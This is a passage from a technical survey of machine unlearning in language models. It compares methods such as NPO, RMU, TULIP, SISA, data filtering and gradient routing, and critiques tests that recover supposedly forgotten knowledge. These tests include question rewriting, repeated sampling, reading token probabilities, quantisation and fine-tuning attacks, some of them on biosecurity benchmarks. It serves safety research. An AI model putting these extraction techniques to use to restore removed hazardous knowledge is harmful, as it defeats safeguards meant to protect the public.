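If $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is its square, 0.36. If training turns $h$ into $(0, 4)$, the loss is zero because $h$ is now perpendicular to the token's vector $w$. A retain term keeps every layer's activations for other data close to their original values.

Kim and colleagues compared TULIP with the older methods and with LUNAR, which redirects activations for the forget set towards those that accompany refusals. The table gives forget quality on TOFU's 10% task, with utility in brackets.

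| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.00 (0.79) | 0.00 (0.48) | 0.00 (0.50) |
| NPO | 0.00 (0.94) | 0.00 (0.69) | 0.00 (0.46) |
| RMU | 0.04 (0.94) | 0.10 (0.87) | 0.03 (0.74) |
| LUNAR | 0.16 (0.87) | 0.37 (0.76) | 0.11 (0.55) |
| TULIP | 0.72 (0.94) | 0.16 (0.88) | 0.51 (0.81) |

TULIP did best on two of the three models. NPO scored much worse than Zhang and colleagues had reported on different models, so a method's success may depend heavily on the model and the settings. In both papers, the researchers' own method did best, and they may have tuned it more carefully than the others. TULIP's loss removes only the part of the activation that points towards one output token, so the fact may survive in some other form.

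Other methods look for the individual weights that matter most. The procedure in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) doesn't need the original documents, which a company may already have deleted. It first prompts the model for information about a subject, and a second language model builds a new prompt around the answer. It then runs the first model on this new prompt and uses the gradients to identify the weights that hold the knowledge. *Don't Forget It!* instead uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, partly because the changes that RMU makes to the weights are hard to interpret.

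Knowledge editing is a related technique that replaces a fact instead of removing it. An edited model might give Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, while a model trained on nothing about the tower would have no particular tendency to give that answer.

### Prompts and filters that leave the weights alone

Some methods called unlearning work through the input. *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) builds a prompt from an optional instruction, several labelled examples and the question. According to *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), the method applies to text classification and flips the labels of the examples to forget. For example, if a model learned to call a film review positive, a prompt to make it forget the review would label it "negative" and include other reviews with correct labels. The model should then classify the review more as if it had never trained on it.

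*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* objects that this tests classification more than knowledge, and that making a model give wrong answers is not the same as making it forget. The prompt also has to contain the text the model is supposed to forget, which is a drawback if the text is private. A simpler version instructs the model not to discuss a subject. In either case the weights are unchanged, and the effect ends when the prompt is removed.

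A provider can also run a second program that filters out requests or answers on a forbidden subject, or can prevent the model from choosing certain tokens. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes a more elaborate method, which trains a smaller assistant model to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, the opposite of the usual goals. While the main model generates text, the software subtracts the assistant's token scores from the main model's. If both models give a high score to the name of an invented author's home town, the subtraction cancels much of that score. On other subjects, the assistant's scores don't strongly favor any token, so the main model's answer stays the same.

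This method reached a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU's 1% task, where the maximum is 1. The main model's weights had not changed, and without the subtraction it would have answered as before. TOFU's score can therefore show that a system behaves like a retrained model on the test questions, but not that information has been removed from the weights.

Prompts and filters are the only kinds of "unlearning" that need no change to the model, and a provider can add or remove them in minutes. They may be enough to keep a commercial chatbot from revealing something, but if the weights are public, anyone can run the model without them. Conversely, Xu and colleagues warn that removing a fact from the weights does not remove it from saved memories, search indexes or caches, and a chatbot that loads saved notes at the start of a session would get the fact back through its input.

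## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is gone

When an unlearned model answers a question wrongly, its weights may have lost the fact, or they may still hold it in a form that an ordinary question doesn't bring out. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949 and everything else is the same, and suppose that a developer in each world trains a model and applies the same unlearning method to it. If the method really removes the fact, nobody can tell from the finished weights which world a model comes from. In symbols,

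$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ stands for the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Researchers don't have a version of the model that never learned the fact, so they try to extract the fact from the unlearned model. If they succeed, the weights still held the fact, provided that a model that had never learned it would fail the same test. A failed attempt is weak evidence of removal, because another attempt might have worked. Some attempts need only a chat window, while others need the model's token probabilities or its weights.

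### Rewriting the question

Any user can check for unlearned knowledge by rephrasing a question. Deeb and Roger describe early work in which changing only the question format recovered information from a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for wording that draws out unlearned answers. One language model rewrites a question, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge (another copy of the rewriting model) scores how much of the correct answer the reply contains. The program keeps the best rewrites and varies them, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts. The table gives the share of 400 questions from TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, on which a small Llama model revealed the answer at least once. The middle column shows results for 1,000 random answers with no refinement of the prompt.

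| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 answers, no refinement | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 2.0% | 45.25% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 0% | 4.75% | 22.0% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |

Rybak and colleagues also tested unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 biosecurity questions from WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge. On the plain questions, the models scored between 21% and 32%, about the same as guessing. REBEL raised the score to 93% for one model trained to give answers such as "I don't know", but only to 31% for the one unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term.

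These figures probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained. The model that rewrites the questions is given the correct answer and instructed not to include it, but sometimes includes it anyway. In one published example, the rewritten question that counted as a success named the city it was supposed to extract. (The tested model had already named the city in reply to the plain question, but the judge missed it.) On the multiple-choice questions, the search checks the probabilities of the four options and stops as soon as the correct one ranks first. A model with no knowledge of a subject may favour different options under different wordings, so thousands of attempts could easily produce a success by chance.

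Testing a retrained model would show how often this happens, but Rybak and colleagues report no such control. Some methods' low scores suggest that luck is not the whole explanation, though a badly damaged model might give the same letter whatever the wording.

REBEL's search needs the correct answer to score each attempt, so a person who lacks the answer cannot run it. The same was true of Jiang and Haghtalab's search for input vectors that produce a chosen text. Even a genuine recovery by REBEL therefore shows only that some wording brings out a fact, not that someone who needed the fact could find that wording.

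### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning benchmarks let the model pick its most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. Chatbots usually sample their tokens at random, so an answer that never appears in the benchmark may still turn up in practice. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how often. They score each answer between 0 and 1 for how much it gives away, and take the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers:

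$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

If each answer reveals the fact with probability $r$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers reveals it is $1-(1-r)^k$. For example, a fact that appears in 2% of answers will appear at least once in 128 answers about 92% of the time.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer an explanation for such answers. Unlearning often makes the first informative token of an answer improbable. If the software picks that token anyway, the model assigns very high probability to the rest of the answer.

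Researchers used a Llama model with about a billion parameters to generate 200 answers to each question about the authors it was meant to forget in TOFU's 10% task. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | One answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
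| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but this seems too strong given the retrained model's score. That model had never seen the facts, yet it scored 0.622 with 128 answers, presumably because many facts about invented authors can be guessed. The original model scored 0.264 higher, and NPO closed about half of that gap. BLUR-NPO scored below the retrained model.

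One example of guessing in the paper comes from the news articles in the MUSE benchmark. A question asks for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The model unlearned with NPO wrote something irrelevant under greedy decoding, but it produced the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 randomly sampled answers, as did the retrained model.

RULE repeatedly samples the model's own answers during unlearning, finds those that give a fact away, and adds them to the forget set. It scored 0.041, far below the retrained model, and the model's score on the other authors didn't drop. That is an excellent result for a company that only wants to keep people from seeing the answer. But the model avoids the correct answer much more than ignorance would explain, so it doesn't meet the retraining standard.

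How much unlearned knowledge leaks depends heavily on the sampling settings. One setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most probable tokens. At 0.2, these are the tokens that together make up 20% of the probability. With that setting, the TOFU models leaked hardly more in 128 answers than in one, even when temperature, the other main setting, allowed a lot of randomness. A provider could therefore prevent many of these leaks without changing the weights, though anyone who has the model's files can choose other settings.

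A model can also score low because unlearning damaged its ability to answer. On the biosecurity questions in WMDP, the answers from models unlearned with RMU contained more of the targeted knowledge as more were sampled, while those from a model unlearned with NPO contained none. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option saying "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it in over 90% of cases, and its free-form answers were gibberish. Sampling more gibberish cannot show whether the weights still contain the knowledge.

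### Reading the token probabilities

A model's probabilities can reveal a fact that never appears in the text it generates. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models, DeepSeek 7B and Qwen3 8B, until each reproduced all these details exactly. They then used five unlearning methods to make the models forget one kind of detail for a few of these people.

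Hu and colleagues recovered about 97% of the postcodes that one version of gradient ascent seemed to have removed completely from the DeepSeek model. The model produced nonsense when asked for one of these postcodes. But when the researchers compared only the characters that could come next in a postcode, the correct one usually had the lowest probability, so they chose that character each time.

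This makes sense given how gradient ascent works. Suppose the next digit of a postcode is 7. A model that has never seen this postcode should give 7 about the same probability as the other digits. Gradient ascent makes 7 extremely improbable without targeting the other digits, so 7 is as easy to identify as if it were the most probable digit. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights still depend on the true postcode.

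Unlike Rybak and colleagues, Hu and colleagues ran the test on a retrained model. Choosing the least likely characters did not make its answers more accurate for postcodes and social insurance numbers, and only slightly changed the results for the other details. This is good evidence that the recovered details came from the weights and not from the procedure.

Training models to reply "I don't know" left the underlying information almost intact. The models' most likely valid answer was usually the correct one. On a scale where 0 means no errors, restricting the models to valid answers cut the error from 0.85 to 0.10 for blood types and from 0.82 to 0.03 for years of birth.

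NPO resisted extraction better. It lowers an answer's probability less strongly as the answer becomes improbable, so it is less likely to rank the correct characters last. Hu and colleagues gained little by reading off the NPO model's most likely valid answers. But a search that kept many candidate postcodes came closer to the true ones than the same number of random guesses, so some trace remained. The NPO model had also forgotten less to begin with, particularly years of birth.

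The headline figure comes from a postcode test that covered only five people, with four wordings of the question for each, and it counts correct characters, not whole postcodes. The models had also learned the details in fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning, and details learned that way may not resemble a postcode learned from a web page in pretraining. This kind of test requires the model's files, or at least an interface that exposes the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so someone who can only read a chatbot's replies can't run it.

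### Storing the weights less precisely

Developers often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights so that it takes up less memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that quantising an unlearned model could bring back part of what it had forgotten. This could happen when rounding erases the small changes that unlearning made to the weights. For example, if unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and the rounded format allows only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.5.

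Quantisation has an advantage as a test because rounding adds no facts, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the weights. If rounding gave enough weights the values they would have had without unlearning, it would also partly restore the earlier weights. Only someone who can convert the model's files could do this.

Hu and colleagues also tried quantisation on their invented people, but it recovered little on its own. Combining it with reading the probabilities helped somewhat, though how they read the probabilities mattered far more. They argue that private details differ from general knowledge, since a postcode has one exact form and is unconnected with anything else the model has learned. The rounding example suggests that their unlearning methods may instead have moved the weights too far for rounding to cancel the change. Either way, the 2024 result doesn't hold for every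 kind of information, and a model that passes a quantisation test may fail other tests.

### Training the model again

In a relearning test, researchers train the unlearned model a little further to see whether the forgotten knowledge comes back. In early versions, they trained it on some of the deleted material and measured how quickly its answers recovered. Rybak and colleagues cite a paper in this line of work, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, among evidence that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning.

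The main objection to tests that retrain a model is that the retraining may teach it the answers. If a researcher trains a model on a page it was meant to unlearn, the model may then answer questions about that page from what it learned during the test. The speed of relearning doesn't show whether the knowledge had survived, because nobody knows how many training steps a model would need if the knowledge were gone. Training on some pages of a book and asking about others helps only partly, since one page often reveals what happens on another.

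To test whether a model still holds facts it was made to forget, Deeb and Roger use facts that don't follow from one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. They make the model forget a set of such facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. If its accuracy on that fifth recovers, the model still held those facts, because the retraining could not have taught them.

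They used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Some questions asked for the years of twentieth-century events. Others came from MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, or from WMDP, after they had removed questions that overlapped. They tested gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, and measured success with the ratio

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

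For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Guessing can't explain this, because a model that knew nothing would score about 25% on four-option questions, which is a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model scored 80%.

Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates, so weak unlearning doesn't explain the recovery either.

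Two further experiments check the test itself. In one, Deeb and Roger invented people with random years of birth and gave the usual retraining to a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the fifth of the facts left out of retraining was at most 31.2%, not far above chance, so training on some birth years barely helped the model guess the others.

In the other experiment, they made sure the facts were still in the model. They taught it a set of birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, although the first half was unchanged. Retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect facts that are known to remain in a model after unlearning, at least in this artificial setup.

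### Where the relearning evidence is less clear

Some unlearning methods worked better on random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by ordinary fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent with a retain term or after training on wrong answers, and only RMU still had a high rate. They suspect that what a model learns in a short round of fine-tuning is relatively superficial and easier to remove than what it learned in pretraining. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts just before making it forget them, may make unlearning look better than it is.

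An earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported recovering the birthdays. The dataset accidentally contained a few names twice, with different years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. Their openness about this is reassuring, but small flaws in the data can easily distort a relearning test. The control with random birthdays is also weak evidence about real events, because no model has learned everything about the twentieth century except the dates.

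The recovery on real events is still hard to explain by leakage from one fact to another. A low recovery rate is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest.

How readily forgotten material returns also depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that training on related subjects has less of an advantage than a benchmark called BLUR had suggested. BLUR had given different kinds of data different numbers of training steps, and had measured recovery only at the end, although it could peak earlier. When the researchers gave every kind of data the same number of steps and took the highest score during training, most of the advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, placeholder text in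 mock Latin restored the material about as well as text about Harry Potter.

The mock Latin experiment suggests, but doesn't prove, that the facts about Harry Potter came back. Relearning tests face the objection that the further training teaches the model the answers, and mock Latin can't teach it anything about Harry Potter. But the experiment scored replies by their word overlap with the original model's replies. Unlearning can leave a model producing broken text, and further training might restore ordinary sentences, which share many words with the original replies even if the facts in them are wrong.

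In their main experiment, Yoon and colleagues made a Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, retrained it, and then asked for each forgotten author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. They used a stricter score, counting an answer only if it contained the exact name. The retraining used one of two sets of questions. One set covered other facts about the same ten authors, and the other asked for the names of different authors in nearly the same wording as the test questions.

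Retraining on similarly worded name questions about different authors brought back far more of the forgotten names than retraining on other facts about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, for example, the name questions restored some names within a few training steps, while the other facts restored none. SCRUB, another unlearning method, suppressed the names sooner than the other methods did, but retraining on name questions brought them all back.

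Yoon and colleagues conclude that shared syntax matters more than shared subject. They measure it with an edit distance $d$, the number of single-character changes that turn one sentence into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

By this measure, the name questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the questions about the same authors 0.23.

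But the two sets also differ in what they ask for. The questions about the same authors give the name and ask for something else, such as the city of birth, while the test gives the city and asks for the name. The reversal curse may therefore partly explain why this set failed. A fairer comparison would use questions about the same authors that also ask for a name.

Given the syntax result, poor recovery in a relearning test may come from retraining data in the wrong form, so two unlearning methods can be compared fairly only if researchers try several forms on both. Deeb and Roger retrain and test on the same multiple-choice format, so their retraining may work partly by restoring the model's willingness to answer in that format. This doesn't weaken their conclusion that the facts were still there, because the format doesn't supply the dates the model is asked to recall.

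A relearning test also doesn't predict how well prompts can recover knowledge. Rybak and colleagues found that models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO had similar scores on WMDP before any attack, and regained accuracy along similarly shaped curves when retrained. But rewriting the questions succeeded for 60% of them with NPO and 33% with SimNPO. On TOFU, the order was reversed. The comparisons had no retrained control, but they don't support the idea that knowledge a model relearns quickly must also be easy to recover with prompts.

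### Methods that try to resist recovery

These tests may demand too much, since Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to get at. Nobody can retrain a commercial model through its chat window, and a criminal who has the model's weights, the skill to retrain it and several hundred relevant facts may not need its help with the rest. This objection is weaker for a model whose weights are public, because one person can retrain it and share the result with everyone.

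Several groups have tried to make retraining fail. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material, which leaves less information for fine-tuning to use. According to the title of the 2024 paper that introduced it, RepNoise "effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning". Deeb and Roger obtained a protected model from its developers and fine-tuned it with a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. With the best settings, it recovered about as well as an unprotected model. A defence against fine-tuning can fail in this way because attackers can try many settings, and its developers have to guess which ones they will use.

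Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, according to its own developers.

A different approach, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights that behave much the same after small changes, so that a little further training shouldn't undo the forgetting. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a version of NPO that uses this approach on news articles, along with NPO-SURE, a method from the 2024 paper on quantisation. With both methods, more of the information meant to be forgotten leaked as more answers were sampled. Protection against one kind of recovery evidently doesn't carry over to every other kind, though this result doesn't measure how well the methods resist the attacks they were designed for.

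Yoon and colleagues propose a simpler remedy. If a model forgets only how to answer questions in a particular form, the forget set should contain the same questions in many forms. They report that paraphrasing the questions before unlearning suppresses later recovery, speeds up forgetting, and does less harm to the model's other abilities. The remedy is promising because it addresses a cause they had identified, but so far the only evidence for it is their own.

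RULE's low leakage on TOFU's invented authors also does not show that its unlearning would survive retraining or an inspection of its token probabilities. Reisizadeh and colleagues tuned RULE to their own measure of leakage, and it did much worse on news articles than on invented authors. On the articles, its score with 128 answers was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO, and its performance on material it was supposed to keep fell from 0.32 in the original model to 0.20.

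### Knowledge that returns after real removal

Even if a method removes a fact from the weights, a user can supply it again in the prompt, as Shumailov and others pointed out in 2024. A model that has forgotten where an invented author was born will name the city if the user pastes in the author's biography. The model can also combine the pasted facts with everything else it knows, which matters more when the subject is dangerous. Someone who supplies a missing piece of technical information may get help using it, because unlearning left the model's general understanding of the field in place.

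This limits what unlearning can do for safety, but it isn't evidence that the weights still held the fact, because the information comes from the user and is only in the working state. A test that lets the answer slip into the prompt can't distinguish information supplied there from knowledge left in the weights, which is why the city in REBEL's example is a problem. Xu and colleagues suggest that a removal request should come with a policy on whether the system may use the information again if somebody reintroduces it.

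Further training can also unintentionally undo earlier training. Ji and others use "elasticity" to mean the tendency of fine-tuned models to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour when trained further. This would fit Deeb and Roger's finding that facts from pretraining came back easily while most of the birthdays learned in fine-tuning did not, but they were not testing for elasticity, and the two effects may have different causes.

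Elasticity is a reset in that the model reverts to earlier behaviour, but training causes it by changing the weights. It gives no reason to think a prompt could do the same. It is mainly a problem for developers, who often update a model after unlearning. If training on placeholder text can undo part of the forgetting, an ordinary update might too. Xu and colleagues therefore treat persistence as a separate requirement and want developers to repeat their tests after later updates.

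## Experiments that keep knowledge out during training or rebuild the model

Most unlearning methods make small changes to a finished model, and brief further training often brings the knowledge back. A developer willing to spend more can instead control how the weights form during training, or rebuild them afterward.

### Retraining from saved checkpoints

Restoring an old checkpoint to delete one record also loses everything the model learned later. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, limit this loss with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. They split the data into shards, train a separate model on each shard, and combine the models' answers by vote. Each record is in only one shard, so it can influence only one model.

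Suppose a company has a million records in ten equal shards. To delete one record, it retrains one model on 99,999 records, instead of a single model on 999,999. It can save more by dividing each shard into ten slices. Training then begins with the first slice, continues with the first two, and so on, and the company saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. If the deleted record is in the last slice, the company goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats only the final stage, which is about 18% of that model's training. Averaged over all possible positions of the record, the share it has to repeat with $R$ slices is

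$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

or 70% for ten slices. Deleting one record therefore costs about 7% of a full retraining on average.

The saving shrinks when many people ask for deletion at once, because their records are in different shards. With ten shards, $K$ random requests affect an average of $1 - 0.9^K$ of the models, which is 65% for ten requests and 96% for thirty. If the company can predict who is likely to ask, it can put those people's records in the same shards.

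SISA restores earlier weights in the affected model, then continues training without the deleted record. It therefore meets the retraining standard by design and doesn't need a relearning test.

SISA's main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested it on classifiers, with 20 shards of 50 slices each. For a handful of deletions, it was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and the right category was among the network's top five predictions 19.45 percentage points less often.

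With ten shards, starting every model from the same pretrained network reduced the loss in accuracy to about four points on another set of images. But SISA can't delete anything from the shared network, which was trained beforehand. Splitting the data would probably also hurt large language models, which depend on enormous amounts of text. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still applies the method to image classifiers.

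### Filtering the pretraining data

If a developer knows in advance what a model should not learn, the simplest approach is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. For the final phase, which used more specialised text, they also tried running the flagged documents through a small classifier and keeping those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share discarded from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

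The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. They scored close to chance on biosecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark when they had to rate each answer separately. On multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations for harmful text. (O'Brien and colleagues used only questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.)

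The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on up to 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning the material more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken ones. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biosecurity scores unchanged. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering prevents a model from acquiring it.

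The protection is modest in money terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not very much, and expect collecting the text to be harder.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to fill the gap left by filtering by training models on deliberately incorrect documents about biological threats. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

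Maiwald and colleagues repeated the filtering experiment on protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids the way text models predict words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. The effect grew with model size. The researchers cite two other 2026 studies that found the same trend in text models of up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion parameters.

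Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, to at most about $80 for the largest model. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent on medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. A model that had never been trained on medical text should learn medicine at the filtered model's pace, so the gradient ascent must have made the subject harder to learn. This is useful for safety but goes beyond the retraining standard.

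Maiwald and colleagues call filtering training data one of the most common safeguards for models with public weights. They name two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out viral data. It is harder to tell how well filtering works in the leading chatbots. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several large developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked the result.

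### Steering knowledge into removable weights

A filter has to recognise unwanted text, and the model is trained on whatever the filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed training the model on the unwanted text while controlling which weights it changes. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight, which is used to adjust that weight to improve the prediction. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the text, so that unwanted material mostly changes a reserved group of weights. The developer deletes those weights after training.

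Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a stricter version. Let $\theta_F$ be the reserved weights, $\theta_R$ all the others, $L$ the prediction error and $\eta$ the step size. For text labelled as unwanted, the update is

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F} L, \qquad \theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R$$

For text labelled as safe, the software sets the reserved weights $\theta_F$ to zero while the model makes its prediction, then updates only the remaining weights $\theta_R$. This trains the rest of the network to work without $\theta_F$. For unlabelled text, the software updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer sets $\theta_F$ to zero permanently.

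A developer who has the labels could filter the data instead, so the case for routing depends on an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned a subject, they also help predict unlabelled text about it. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the subject.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left about 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training included only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. More knowledge of Spanish leaked into the remaining weights in smaller models.

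Labels also mattered in the earlier experiments. Cloud and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters to forget stories that mention forests or trees, then retrained them on 64 such stories. Filtering resisted this retraining better than routing when every story was correctly labeled, but worse when some labels were missing. Routing also made the models worse at other stories.

In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the training updates from only 20 virology-related words to reserved weights. They deleted those weights, repaired the model with a little general training, and retrained it on two biosecurity texts. Its prediction error on other biosecurity texts was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on general web text. The increase was nearly the same when they excluded the 20 words from the measurement, so the reserved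 weights had held knowledge beyond those words. However, retraining on two texts is a very mild test of whether the model can relearn what was removed.

Shilov and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia text, 3.7% of which was about biology. They fine-tuned each model on a mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

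| How the researchers removed biology | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Routing biology into removable weights | 92 million |

Routing and filtering were about equally durable, and both were far more so than RMU. The small gap between routing and the narrower filter may have little to do with biology, because the routed model was also slightly worse at everything else. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5–6%. These token counts can't be compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, because their models were much larger and they measured recovery differently.

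Routing produces two models from a single training run, so the developer can give trusted researchers the version that still has the reserved weights and release the other. But Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, and their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to reinforcement learning, with models of up to eight billion parameters.

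### Training a new model to copy an unlearned one

Filtering and routing don't help with a model that has already been trained. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a new network can copy such a model's desired behaviour without its unwanted knowledge.

Researchers trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A network that started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model. Two models can therefore give practically the same outputs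 while one retains knowledge of a language the other never learned.

A model without the unwanted knowledge is usually not available to copy, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the knowledge in an existing model with an ordinary unlearning method and trained a randomly initialised network to copy the result, a process called distillation. They tested this with Korean, and with multiplication and division in a model meant to keep addition and subtraction. The unwanted knowledge was much harder to retrain into the new networks than into the unlearned models they had copied, and some of the new networks were nearly as resistant as models trained on filtered data.

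A network trained to copy an unlearned model can only be as good as that model. On arithmetic, RMU reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, compared with 80% for the best method, and suppressed multiplication and division less completely. The network that copied the RMU model was also easier to retrain. Hu and colleagues recovered private details, such as postcodes, from unlearned models' probabilities. A network trained to match those probabilities might learn the same clues, and Lee and colleagues' experiments with languages and arithmetic would not reveal this.

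Starting again from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights only partly. Their method, UNDO, sets

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

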